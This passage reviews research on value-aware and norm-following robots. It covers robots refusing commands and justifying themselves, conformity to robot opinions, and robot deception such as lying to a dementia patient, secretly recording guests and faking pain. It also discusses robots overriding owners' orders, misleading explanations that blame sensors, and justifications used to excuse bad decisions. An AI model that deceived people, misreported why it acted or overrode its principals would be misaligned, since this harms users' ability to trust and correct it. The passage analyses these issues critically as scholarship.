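*From labs to living rooms*, a 2024 preprint by Kinga Ciupińska, Agnieszka Wykowska and Davide De Tommaso, examined how people react when a robot violates their values. Participants responded to 30 scenarios in which iCub, a child-sized humanoid, violated privacy, freedom or household norms to varying degrees. They were most tolerant of violations of freedom and least tolerant of violations of norms, with privacy in between. They also took longer to respond to more severe violations.

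Ciupińska and colleagues conclude that people tend to put social norms above other principles, and that designers should take this into account. But the ranking depends on which violations the researchers chose. For example, most people would rather have a robot break a norm by interrupting their conversation than restrict their freedom by locking them in a room. Even if people tolerate losing some freedom, that does not make it right for a robot to restrict them.

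### Whose values the models detect

Language models are appealing for interpreting a home because they have learned from a vast amount of text about how people live. But Abbo and Belpaeme warn that the training data reflect the values of only part of the world's population. The project therefore tested language models, image generators and vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The researchers wanted to know whether vision-language models could serve as value detectors by picking out what matters to people in a scene.

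Abbo and Belpaeme report that the models varied in how closely they aligned with Western-centric values, but showed potential for value-aware robots. This suggests that a designer can reduce the Western slant by choosing a model carefully, and that results from one model are a poor guide to another. Models have changed a great deal since then, so a designer would have to repeat the tests on whichever model the robot uses.

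The robot also has to judge how much a value matters to the household. A model might detect that a visitor has walked in with shoes on but misjudge how seriously the family takes this, because the picture may look the same whether they consider it a trivial lapse or a real insult. The robot would have to learn this from the household. It could ask, or the family could give it written rules, although the model would still have to recognise when each rule applied.

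The researchers plan to reduce the bias by training the models further and changing their instructions. To know whether this had worked, they would need judgements from people with other backgrounds, and so far they have few. All 43 papers in the review were written in North America or Western Europe, although a few of the studies included participants from Brazil or China. The focus groups were Italian, and the participants in the 2025 experiment were students and researchers at Ghent University. All of these people could approve of a robot that would still offend a family from Lagos or Osaka. The planned user studies would therefore be most informative if they included people from groups not yet studied.

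### Two robots against one person

A robot that talks about values could also influence what people think. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) seated each of 17 participants between two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces. Participants chose which of two words better described each set of pictures. The researchers had picked sets that both words fitted about equally well. After the participant answered, each robot gave its own answer, and the participant could then change theirs.

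The robots also described pictures, and they differed only in what they said about them. In one round, the "non-value-aware" robot said it liked the pastel colours in a picture of a man hugging a girl. The "value-aware" robot said its picture of a mother and daughter made it think of parenthood, and that it was wonderful to have someone taking care of you.

The table shows how often participants changed their answers. The numbers of trials follow from the published percentages.

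| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Answers changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 | 2.83% |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 | 1.02% |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 | 22.73% |

People gave way to two robots much more often than to one. The difference between the value-aware robot and the other was not significant, but with only four changes between them, the study could hardly have detected a real difference. The descriptions also seem to have come after the word questions in each round, so participants would have answered at least the first seven questions before the robots differed.

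It is unclear how far these results would apply in a home. Participants lost nothing by changing an answer, because neither word was wrong. The study also made no comparison with human partners, who might have swayed people more. The statistical tests compared individual trials, although the same 17 people produced all of them, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the value-aware robot. They also rated it as more loyal, at 4.29 versus 3.82 on a six-point scale. But the researchers had scripted every line, so neither robot had any values. A few warm sentences were enough to make one seem more committed to the group. A manufacturer could exploit this by selling a robot that talks about caring for the family but has no such value in its program.

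### When the norm itself is bad

A robot that reads every situation correctly can still do harm if it follows bad norms. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue that researchers too often assume that norms represent good behaviour for robots to learn. The seven troubles are norm biases, paternalism, tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and norm change caused by technology.

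Coggins and Steinert illustrate bias with a robot receptionist in western Europe that asks visitors to uncover their faces. Most people would take off their sunglasses, but some Muslim women would have reason to object. (The paper refers to women who wear a hijab, which normally leaves the face visible, so the example fits the niqab better.) The designers would have excluded these women unintentionally, by asking people much like themselves what a receptionist should do.

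Involving more people helps only partly. If designers choose the norms, they may impose their own ideas of good conduct, for instance by building a robot that ignores any order containing a swear word. If users vote, 51% can overrule the other 49%. A guest in someone's home is usually outnumbered and has no vote. The guest would fare no better under the nine focus-group designs that put an owner or administrator in charge. SONAR's learning method has a similar weakness because it follows the average. If everyone in a family speaks softly except a grandfather who is hard of hearing, the robot will learn to speak too softly for him.

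A robot that learns by watching people may also learn norms that few of them support. Coggins and Steinert cite research on American students who joined in heavy drinking because each wrongly believed that the others approved of it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A robot that watched these students would conclude that a good host keeps refilling glasses. If a student asked why it had poured another drink, it might say, "Because people here expect it." That explanation would be faithful to the robot's reasoning but would strengthen the misunderstanding that sustains the norm. The robot could partly avoid this by saying that it had only seen people drink a lot and did not know whether they wanted to.

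Other norms are unjust even though most people support them. Coggins and Steinert point to racial segregation in the United States, which most white Americans once accepted. They add that people who reject a norm may keep following it out of habit. At home, a family that believes in equality may still leave serving guests to the daughter, and a robot that learned from them might always hand her the tray.

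The architectures differ in how easily they could pick up such a norm and how easily someone could notice it. SONAR cannot yet learn it, because it adapts only the meanings of words such as "medium", but its designers want later versions to learn norms too. In the framework of Tomic and colleagues, somebody would have to write must((daughter, serve, guest)), and anyone who read the list of norms would see the problem. A language model might produce the same behaviour without the norm appearing in writing.

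SONAR partly avoids the problem of outdated norms because it keeps learning from recent observations. If people began to stand further apart during an epidemic, it could learn the new distance, whereas a hand-coded rule about handshakes would stay in force until somebody removed it.

Robots would not necessarily do better without norms, as the delivery robot on Forbes Avenue showed. Coggins and Steinert ask researchers only to consider these problems when building robots with norms, not to give up on norms.

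One possible remedy is to let a robot's values overrule its norms. A robot that valued equity could share the task of serving among the whole family. But if a value is only a preference over states of the world, as VALAWAI defines it, a father who wants his daughter to serve has a value too. The definition alone does not determine whose preference should take priority. Abbo and Belpaeme link this definition to contractualism, a family of ethical theories that emphasises respect for each person's preferences, so the robot would at least have to take the daughter's preference into account.

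To do that, it would first have to find out what she wants. It could ask her, much as the focus-group participant suggested for conflicting orders, but it would have to choose the moment carefully. If the guests were listening, she might say she was happy to serve even if she wasn't.

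## Robots that refuse a command and say why

A robot that considered the daughter's wishes might have to refuse her father's order to hand her the tray, and he would probably ask why. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe a robot that decides whether to obey a command and gives its reason if it refuses. The robot runs on DIARC, the software architecture that the ShopWorld team also used.

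### The first check that fails

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. The table gives an example for each. The refusals in quotation marks are the robot's own words, and the others are illustrations.

| Condition | Command | Refusal if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it | Iron this shirt | "Sorry, I do not know how to do that" |
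| Capacity: it is physically able to do it | Lift this box | I can't, because my arm is broken |
| Timing: it is free to do it now | Make some tea | I can't until I have finished helping your mother |
| Role: it has a duty to obey this speaker | Follow me (from a stranger in the street) | I don't take orders from you |
| Norms: the act breaks none | Walk forward (at the edge of a desk) | "But, it is unsafe" |

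The program works through these in a different order. It first looks for a script or plan that would achieve the goal, and says it doesn't know how if it finds none. It then considers the speaker's role and the robot's norms together, using the rule

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can give the robot any goal except those that only an administrator may set. The permission comes from the only norm in the example, a safety norm that lets the robot leave a goal undone if achieving it might harm anyone, including the robot. The robot can still fail to achieve a goal it has adopted, perhaps because its arm is broken. It then explains the cause if it knows it, and otherwise says only that it cannot achieve the goal.

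In a demonstration, a person told a Nao standing on a desk to walk forward. The robot adopted the goal because it had not yet detected the edge. Its sonar then detected the drop, and it said, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the command, the robot already believed there was no support, so the safety norm blocked the goal and it replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person said, "I will catch you." The safety norm allows exceptions, and the robot accepted this as one, so it walked forward when the person gave the command again.

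These answers are faithful because each is based on the belief that stopped the robot. But the robot trusted the person's promise to catch it. The published rules don't check whether the person can catch a robot or intends to.

The order of the checks can also hide the most important reason for refusing. Suppose a burglar tells the robot to pick a neighbour's lock. If the robot has no script for picking locks, it will say that it doesn't know how, without having considered whether it should. The answer is true, but the burglar could reasonably conclude that the robot would help if somebody taught it how.

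### Questions that imply willingness

A robot can give the same impression by asking a question. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams describe a person who tells a robot to "break her phone" when the robot knows of two women with phones. The robot asks, "Should I break Shauna's phone or Leah's phone?"

The robot would never break either one. A robot's language software usually works out what a command refers to before any moral reasoning begins, and the robot asks for clarification as soon as the software finds more than one possible match.

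A listener is likely to interpret the robot's question differently. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to ask only for information that is relevant and needed. A robot that would refuse to break either phone doesn't need to know which one the speaker means, so asking implies that it would break one of them. If the speaker answers "Leah's" and the robot refuses, it still hasn't ruled out breaking Shauna's.

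Jackson's doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), reports an experiment on this with 60 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They read about a robot in front of two computers, both important pieces of laboratory equipment. On a seven-point scale, they rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Then 29 of them imagined telling the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other 31 imagined telling it to destroy "the computer". In both cases, the robot asked whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

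In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams repeated the experiment with videos of a Pepper robot and a person who told it either to inspect a computer or to knock one over. They analysed answers from 58 people, 29 in each group. Before the command, participants clearly thought knocking over a computer was wrong.

In both experiments, people who had heard the robot ask which computer to damage raised their ratings more than the other group did, both of how willing the robot was to do the damage and of how acceptable they found it themselves. In the video experiment, the groups differed by about one standard deviation on each question, which is a large difference. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are if the groups really differ than if they don't, was 331 for the robot's perceived willingness and 310 for participants'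 own views. Anything above 100 usually counts as decisive evidence.

The evidence that the robot's question caused the change is weaker. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request itself may have made the act seem more acceptable, since only one group heard a person ask for something harmful. Participants may also have inferred that the computer was already broken, or that the person had a good reason. The experiments measured only what people said immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the change lasts or affects what people do. They also did not compare the robot with a human speaker, so a person who asked the same question might have had just as much influence.

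### Checking the norms before asking

In Jackson's remedy, the robot checks every possible meaning of the command before it replies. For each meaning, the program makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows and looks for a series of actions that would achieve the goal. It rejects a meaning if the robot could not carry it out, or if doing so would involve a forbidden action or lead to a forbidden state. The robot's reply depends on how many meanings are left.

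| Acceptable meanings | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses, with a reason for each meaning | Told to destroy "the notebook" when there are two, it refuses to destroy either |
| One | States its assumption and starts | Told to get "the vase", it fetches the plastic one and says it cannot get the fragile one |
| Two or more | Asks, but only about the acceptable ones | Told to get "the notebook", it asks whether the person wants the red or the green one |

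If only one meaning of a command is acceptable, the robot acts on it and may guess wrong. The person may have wanted a third vase that the robot could not see. Jackson accepts this risk because the robot has already checked that its action is permissible. Where a mistake would be serious, he suggests that the robot ask for confirmation first.

He tested the new method on 80 people. They watched a video in which a person alone in an office decides that he deserves a bonus and tells Pepper to steal "the cash box". There were two cash boxes, one green and one red. With the old method, Pepper asked which one he meant. With the new method, it refused to steal either. People who saw the refusal thought the robot was more intelligent and less willing to steal, and that its reply was more appropriate. They also considered the theft less permissible themselves, though the evidence for this was weaker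 (a Bayes factor of 18.7, compared with more than 12,000 for the view they attributed to the robot).

This experiment is better evidence that the robot's reply matters, because both groups heard the same request. However, nobody rated the theft before watching the video, so the difference could mean that the question made stealing seem more acceptable, that the refusal made it seem less acceptable, or both. The old method's video also ended before the robot would have refused.

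The new refusals are not very informative. Pepper said that it could not steal the green box "because ‘steal’ is forbidden action", and then said the same about the red one. In the vase example, the robot says that getting the vase "requires a forbidden state" but doesn't mention that the vase is fragile, so its owner would not know to tell it that the vase is sturdier than it looks.

### How harsh a refusal should be

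A robot that refuses a command also has to decide how to phrase the refusal. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Jackson and others based on "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. Refusing on moral grounds threatens the face of the person who made the request, because it implies that they wanted something wrong. The researchers expected people to prefer a robot that matched the harshness of its refusal to how bad the request was.

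Fifty-eight people watched videos of Pepper teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper answers with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

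Participants found the rebuke much too harsh a response to the request for a hint. They found the mild question not harsh enough a response to the request to look in the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker. The robot became significantly less likeable only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint, so a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should probably choose the milder reply. Participants did not find looking in the wallet more acceptable after the mild question than after the rebuke. This fits Jackson's account of clarifying questions, because asking whether someone should be making a request does not imply willingness to carry it out.

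A second experiment, with 118 people, varied whether the robot and the person giving the command appeared male or female. Male participants liked a male-presenting robot more after a strong refusal, but liked a female-presenting one less. When the robot refused a man, participants tended to find it too polite. Participants also judged the robot less harsh if its apparent gender matched their own.

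A designer could use these results to make robots more popular, for instance by making female-presenting robots refuse more gently, but that would build the participants' prejudices into the robots. Basing the wording on how serious the request is would be fairer, though some people will like the robot less.

### Direct and indirect refusals

Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (2026), compared more styles of refusal. An earlier laboratory experiment had tested 31 students, and they repeated it online with 200 people. Participants watched a Furhat robot help two people, Sam and Riley, build circuits. While Sam was out of the room, Riley asked the robot to tamper with a pay code, help him cheat, join in bullying Sam or play a prank on Sam. The robot refused in one of four styles. The table gives the mean ratings on seven-point scales.

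| Style of refusal | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and blunt | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct but formal, with apologies or appeals to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Indirect and familiar, as if among friends | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Indirect, with only a hint of disapproval | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants rated both direct styles as more effective and more appropriate than either indirect one. One participant disliked the hints because the robot "didn’t even give a yes or no", so a teammate could not tell what it meant. A person who isn't sure whether a robot has refused can hardly challenge its reason for refusing.

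The blunt refusal came closest to what participants thought the requests deserved, whichever request Riley made, so the study did not support the idea that each style suits a particular severity. Mott and colleagues suggest that their requests may not have covered a wide enough range. The range of replies may also have been too narrow, since even the blunt one scored below the midpoint for harshness and participants never saw anything like Pepper's rebuke over the hint.

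Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot adjusts its harshness to the violation but always speaks directly. They suggest the blunt style for violations with material consequences and the formal style for social ones. Their results support direct language much more strongly than they support matching the style to the type of violation. Nearly all the participants were North American, and people elsewhere may have different expectations about directness.

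### Participants' concerns about power

The researchers also asked participants what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in a real workplace. Seventeen people raised the robot's ability to enforce its designers' norms, and 16 asked whether the organisation gave it power over the workers. About 15 mentioned its creators' values and biases. About 20 were concerned about the data it collected, and some wanted to know whether it would report Riley to a supervisor.

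These questions were sensible because the robot kept the team's accuracy score and gave out the codes that Sam and Riley needed to get paid. A polite "I'm sorry, I can't do that" means something different when it comes from a machine that can affect someone's wages. To refuse improper requests, a robot must also listen to what people say and judge it. An employer could use the same ability for surveillance.

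Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritize these concerns over finding the best wording, and that in some settings the risks of having a robot respond to violations may outweigh the benefits. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot refuse without recording who asked, but this would conflict with the case for an ethical black box, which needs such records to explain accidents.

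### Norms that depend on the place

Jackson points out that it is wrong to speak loudly in a library but not outside, so a robot that said only "speaking loudly is forbidden" would give people a false idea of its norms.

In the last part of his dissertation, Jackson adds two components to DIARC. One recognises what kind of place the robot is in from a point cloud, a set of points that its sensors have measured on the surfaces around it. The other plans tasks with several steps, taking norms into account. Together they let the robot plan under norms that vary with the place. For example, a robot that has to call someone to the phone could go up to them and speak quietly in a library, but shout across a car park. Jackson tested the combined system on a Husky, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath.

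Jackson describes this as groundwork for more informative refusals. The robot could eventually say that it cannot shout because it is in a library, and its owner would then know both the norm and where it applies. The place is only part of the context, though. If the library is hosting a children's concert, the robot would need something like SONAR's rules about people and occasions to infer that the usual norm does not apply.

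### Whether a refusal overrides the user

Many people dislike the idea of a robot that refuses orders. Slate's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* reports that a British tabloid called the work at Tufts "terrifying". A more serious worry is that the owner, who may know more about the situation, loses control to rules somebody else wrote.

IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* argues that nobody could realistically want a robot to obey everyone it meets. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. They also argue that saying "no" often reveals a misunderstanding. The person at the desk may not have noticed the edge, and once the robot mentioned it, a few words were enough to change the robot's decision.

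This reply is convincing only if the robot gives a specific reason and can act on the answer. The Nao did both, but the robot that mentioned "a forbidden state" gave its owner nothing to correct. However, a robot that accepts every correction is easy to manipulate. If Riley could get the pay code changed by claiming that Sam had agreed, the refusal would protect nobody. A robot could accept an unverified claim when a lie would harm only the speaker, and ask for confirmation when it would harm somebody else.

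People may also give in without questioning the reason. Briggs and Scheutz had people tell a Nao to knock down towers of drink cans, including a red one that it had apparently just built. When they chose the red tower, the robot protested and eventually showed distress. Nearly everyone who chose it while other towers were still standing switched to another one. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests and would have obeyed. But a hidden operator controlled the robot. Its objections were not based on moral reasoning, so a refusal can influence people even when the robot has no good reason for it.

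A wrong refusal can do serious harm. In another example from Briggs and colleagues, a care-home resident asks a robot to come to her room because she needs help. The robot goes with her, which the researchers count as a mistake about its role, because its job is to stay available in the common area. But if her husband is lying on the floor in there, refusing would be a much worse mistake. A robot that said "I have to stay in the common area" would at least give her the chance to explain that it was an emergency. It would then need a rule that lets it leave its post in an emergency, or some way to call a nurse.

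## Robots that justify a choice to people who disagree with it

When norms conflict, a robot may well have to deal with someone who objects, whatever it does. Suppose an elderly man slips in his kitchen, gets up unhurt and asks his care robot not to tell the daughter who looks after him. That evening, she asks the robot how his day went. Mentioning the fall would betray his confidence, but leaving it out would hide a danger from her.

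Suppose the robot tells her, and her father asks why. It could explain by saying, "She asked me how your day went", or justify its choice by saying, "She asked, and your safety matters more than keeping this secret." A 2025 preprint, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on the difference between explaining and justifying.

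### What a justification repairs

In experiments on robots facing norm conflicts, justifications reduced people's moral disapproval and helped the robot recover its perceived trustworthiness, more than mere explanations did. They worked even when the robot's action directly contradicted the participant's own moral view. The researchers replicated the result and then generalised it, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But experiments this large can detect very small effects, so a designer would also need to know how much trust the robot regained.

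The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the specific action that violated a norm while also appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

In the kitchen example, the father might stay angry that the robot told his daughter about the fall, but he can learn something from the justification about how the robot makes decisions. He can expect it to report another fall, and perhaps to keep quiet about his second glass of whisky. From the bare explanation, he might conclude that the robot repeats anything to anyone who asks. This would explain why a justification restores more trust, even if the father never agrees with it. It would also make his renewed trust reasonable, provided the robot really ranks safety above secrecy.

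### Whom people blame for doing nothing

Research on moral dilemmas suggests that staying silent would be a poor way for a robot to avoid blame, though it would work better for a person.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, asked people about a choice between sacrificing one person to save several and doing nothing. Participants generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, but blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing. They blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for making the sacrifice.

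In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (2016), Malle and Scheutz examined whether this depends on the robot's appearance. In the first of their three studies, 633 people read about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board unless somebody switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is working with a headset on. The decision-maker, shown in a drawing, was a repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. Participants learned whether the train had been switched, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated blame on a slider from none at all to the most possible.

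Across the three studies, people blamed the human more for switching the train and the mechanical robot more for not switching it. They did not show this reversal for the humanoid robot. When participants in the earlier experiments read only the words "state-of-the-art robot", they had apparently imagined a machine with little resemblance to a person. Malle and Scheutz also report that the difference between humans and robots can disappear if the wording of the story emphasizes the victims, for instance by saying that the robot will "direct the train toward the single miner".

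In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that both Japanese and American participants placed greater blame on robots that did nothing. The two groups differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents and in which norms they applied to them.

These findings suggest that a robot that does nothing will often have more to justify than one that acts. In the earlier experiments, most participants judged humans and machines by the same criteria, such as how many people lived or died and whether the agent had a choice. People might therefore accept a justification that cites the number of people the robot saved, because they already apply that standard. But about 30% of participants rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent, and they might not accept any justification from one.

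Few robots will control a runaway train, and the results may not apply to a fall in a kitchen, where someone might be hurt but nobody dies. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* also asked how much people would trust the agent as a co-worker, but it combined their answers with ratings of the agent's intelligence and popularity.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) distinguishes moral trust, the belief that an agent is honest and ethical, from capacity trust, the belief that it is able and reliable. Participants judged a human or a robot that had advised somebody either to act or to do nothing. Advisers who recommended action earned more moral trust, with a mean of 4.41 out of 7, than those who recommended doing nothing, with a mean of 3.80. The table gives the means for capacity trust.

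| Advice | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 5.15 | 4.66 |
| Do nothing | 3.86 | 4.19 |

The robots that recommended inaction scored 1.29 points lower than those that recommended action. For humans, the gap was only 0.47. So people may think a robot is less capable because they dislike its moral advice, even though the advice is little evidence of its technical ability. To make people credit the robot's competence despite their disagreement, a justification has to overcome this tendency.

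### Admitting a choice or reporting an error

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports a more limited repair of trust in a related experiment. Participants ran into a hazard with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

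The first explanation repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. The second restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, but not in its benevolence (whether it means well) or integrity (whether it sticks to acceptable principles). The results were similar for human and robotic partners.

The second explanation is close to a justification because it identifies the mission as the priority behind the choice. The recovery in perceived ability fits the idea that people can credit a robot's competence while objecting to what it did. The other two may not have recovered because of the priority itself. The father in the kitchen hears that the robot put his safety first, whereas the participants in this experiment heard that their partner had knowingly accepted a danger to reach the goal sooner, and might do it again. People can correctly conclude from a justification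 that they have good reason not to trust a robot.

The comparison also implies that manufacturers have an awkward incentive to build robots that blame their sensors, because those robots would recover more trust than robots that admit they chose the risk.

### A rule announced in advance

In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) found that a robot's account of its principles barely changed how people judged it. They first showed 348 people videos of a robot or a woman, both called Ray, responding to moral dilemmas, and asked why Ray would behave that way. From the answers, they identified five "ground rules" that people use to explain behaviour: advance yourself, do what is good, advance others, do what is logical and do what is normal.

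In the second study, 410 people watched the robot Ray, a humanoid with a projected face, say that it mainly followed one of these rules. They then watched seven videos in which Ray described morally ambiguous things it had done, such as cheating at trivia because its opponent was cheating, or harming somebody to protect its friends. Participants rated how good each action was and how responsible Ray was for it, and later how much they trusted Ray.

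| Ray's stated rule | Times people gave this kind of explanation in the first study | Mean rating of harming somebody to protect friends (1 = extremely bad, 7 = extremely good) |
|---|---|---|
| Helps itself | 410 | 4.29 |
| Does what is good | 320 | 4.02 |
| Helps others | 158 | 3.30 |
| Does what is logical | 150 | 4.30 |
| Does what is normal | 133 | 3.92 |

Ray's rule had no significant overall effect on how good its actions seemed (p = .103) or how responsible people held it (p = .599). It also made no significant difference to how trustworthy Ray seemed (p = .531), how close people would want to be to it, or whether they said they trusted it, which 59% did. The ratings in the last column did vary more than chance would predict, but when Banks and Koban compared the rules pair by pair, adjusting for participants' attitudes to technology, they found no significant differences. The ratings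 therefore don't establish that people judged Ray most harshly when it had promised to help others and then hurt someone.

They repeated the experiment with the robot in the room, and tested 76 students before the pandemic stopped the sessions. Across both experiments, they report only limited effects, and these were on judgments of responsibility.

The results seem to conflict with the 2025 preprint, but several features of the design could account for this:

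- Ray stated its rule before participants heard about any of its actions, so there was no lost trust to repair.
- The rule was general, so it did not justify any particular action. "I do whatever is good" gives no reason for cheating at trivia.
- Each story already contained a more specific reason, such as protecting friends. All five groups therefore heard something close to a justification, and the general rule had little to add.
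- Every group heard a rule, so the study compared rules with each other and not with silence.

When participants were asked which rule Ray followed, straight after Ray had stated it, only 66% chose the right one. In the groups that heard about goodness or normality, only about half did. People who were more uneasy about new technology were more likely to choose a different rule. Banks and Koban suggest that such people may reject the robot's account of itself in favour of their own.

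The study is therefore weak evidence against justifying a particular action, but better evidence against relying on a slogan. If a care robot introduced itself with "I always do what is good", the slogan would probably help little when the father found out what the robot had told his daughter.

### Lies, hidden cameras and pretended pain

Some norm violations may be impossible to repair. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), 498 people each read about one of three deceptive robots.

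In the first story, a robot helps Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. When she asks when her husband will be home, the robot says he will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the second, a guest called Alex rents a house where a cleaning robot secretly records video while it works. In the third, a robot carries a couch with a shop worker called Anita and says it will be "really sore tomorrow". The robot cannot feel anything, but Anita tells it to stop and asks another colleague to take over.

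Participants rated the robot's behaviour and answered the question "How would you justify what the robot did?" The researchers then counted how many gave one of the common justifications for each story.

| Measure | Lie to Maria | Secret recording | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| People who gave a common justification | 98 of 169 | 38 of 161 | 45 of 166 |
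| People who said it was not justifiable | 10 | 58 | 38 |

People found the lie to Maria and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the pretended soreness. So their disapproval did not depend only on how deceptive they thought the robot was. In Maria's case, most could name a norm that outweighed honesty, either sparing her feelings or preventing harm. For the pretended soreness, nearly all the common justifications were about bonding with colleagues, which is a weak reason for getting out of work, especially when someone else then has to do it.

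People also disagreed widely about Maria. Mean approval was positive, but the standard deviation was 59.4, so many people must have disapproved. A robot in this position would need to justify itself to relatives on both sides. As with false encouragement about pill-sorting, giving Maria herself an honest justification would end the deception.

The secret recording was the hardest to justify. Rosero and colleagues think participants may have experienced it as a betrayal, because the robot used its role as a housekeeper to serve somebody else's purposes. Of the 161 people who read about it, 111 blamed the owner or manager of the house, and only 32 thought that nobody besides the robot had been deceptive. The researchers compare this with a real case in which iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners took pictures of people at home, including one on the toilet, during tests of new software. Contractors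 labelled the images to train future software, and some of them ended up on social media. iRobot confirmed that the people in the pictures had consented to the recording in their user agreements. Consent is a norm, so this was a kind of justification, but Rosero and colleagues argue that the practice was still clearly a problem for the people involved.

These results do not contradict the preprint either, because the robots in the stories never justified themselves. The study measured how easily people could think of a justification, and a robot might offer a better or less credible one. Each kind of deception also appeared in only one story. People might have approved of a robot that secretly filmed a burglar, and they would probably have disapproved of one that lied to a healthy customer about a price.

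People often blamed those behind the robot for the recording, but in the other two stories about three-quarters blamed only the robot. Rosero and colleagues cite experiments in which students who received harsh feedback while studying for an exam blamed a pre-programmed AI agent less than an avatar they believed a person was controlling live. A company could therefore benefit twice from a robot that justifies itself well, because the robot would attract some of the blame for the company's decision and then persuade the listener to drop part of it.

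### A reason that nobody believes from a robot

A justification also has to be believable coming from a machine. An experiment on phantom costs by Lebrun and colleagues shows how an ordinary reason can fail. They asked 292 Americans to imagine that a person or a Nao robot offered them a cookie during a walk, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot said it had just eaten with friends and had cookies left over.

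Participants rated how plausible it was that the speaker had eaten cookies with friends, giving the person a mean of 5.45 out of 7 and the robot 2.75. The less plausible people found the reason, the less they trusted the speaker, the worse they thought its intentions were, and the less willing they were to eat the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues had expected implausibility to damage moral trust more than trust in the speaker's performance, but it was linked to both about equally. A robot that gives an implausible reason may therefore seem incompetent as well as dishonest.

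They also write that plausibility affected suspicions about the robot's intentions more than those about the person's. The opposite appears to be true, because the printed coefficient for the robot is less than half the size of the one for the person. The link between plausibility and trust did not differ significantly between the robot and the person.

The researchers measured plausibility but did not vary it, so some of the link could arise because people who already trust robots are more willing to believe that one has friends. The cookie story also doesn't mention a norm or value, so the researchers tested an explanation rather than a justification.

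It still suggests a limit on what a robot can say to justify itself. If the care robot told the father, "I was worried sick about you", he might doubt that it could worry. Even if he believed it, the worry would be a pretence, like the soreness in the shop. "Your safety matters more than keeping this secret" claims no feelings, and a robot could have such a ranking in its program.

### When a good justification supports a bad decision

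If justifications restore trust whether or not they are true, a robot could use them to excuse almost anything. None of these experiments compared a true justification with a false one, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference, though some offer clues.

The cookie experiment comes closest to testing a false justification, because a Nao cannot eat and its story was therefore untrue. Most participants doubted the story, but those who found it more plausible trusted the robot more. A false "I put your safety first" would be harder to doubt, because almost any care robot could plausibly say it, including one that passes on everything it hears.

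The story about the secret recording shows how easy it is to produce a good reason. The story doesn't include the robot's reason for filming, but 23 people suggested that it was guarding against robberies or other threats, and 15 that it was checking the quality of its cleaning. They had been asked for a justification, so their answers don't show that they believed these reasons. But if untrained participants could invent them in a survey that took under five minutes, the owner of the house could too.

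A true justification can also cause trouble. In the preprint, trust recovered even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice, and some of them may have been right. The father may have known that his daughter would panic and move him into a care home after one harmless slip. If the robot's justification persuades him to keep confiding in it, he may lose more than he would have by distrusting it. *When Robots Say No*, a 2025 paper on trust recovery, cites research by Xie and colleagues that found people decide whether to delegate a task partly by judging the robot's ability and intentions. A justification can make both judgments more favorable without improving the robot's next decision.

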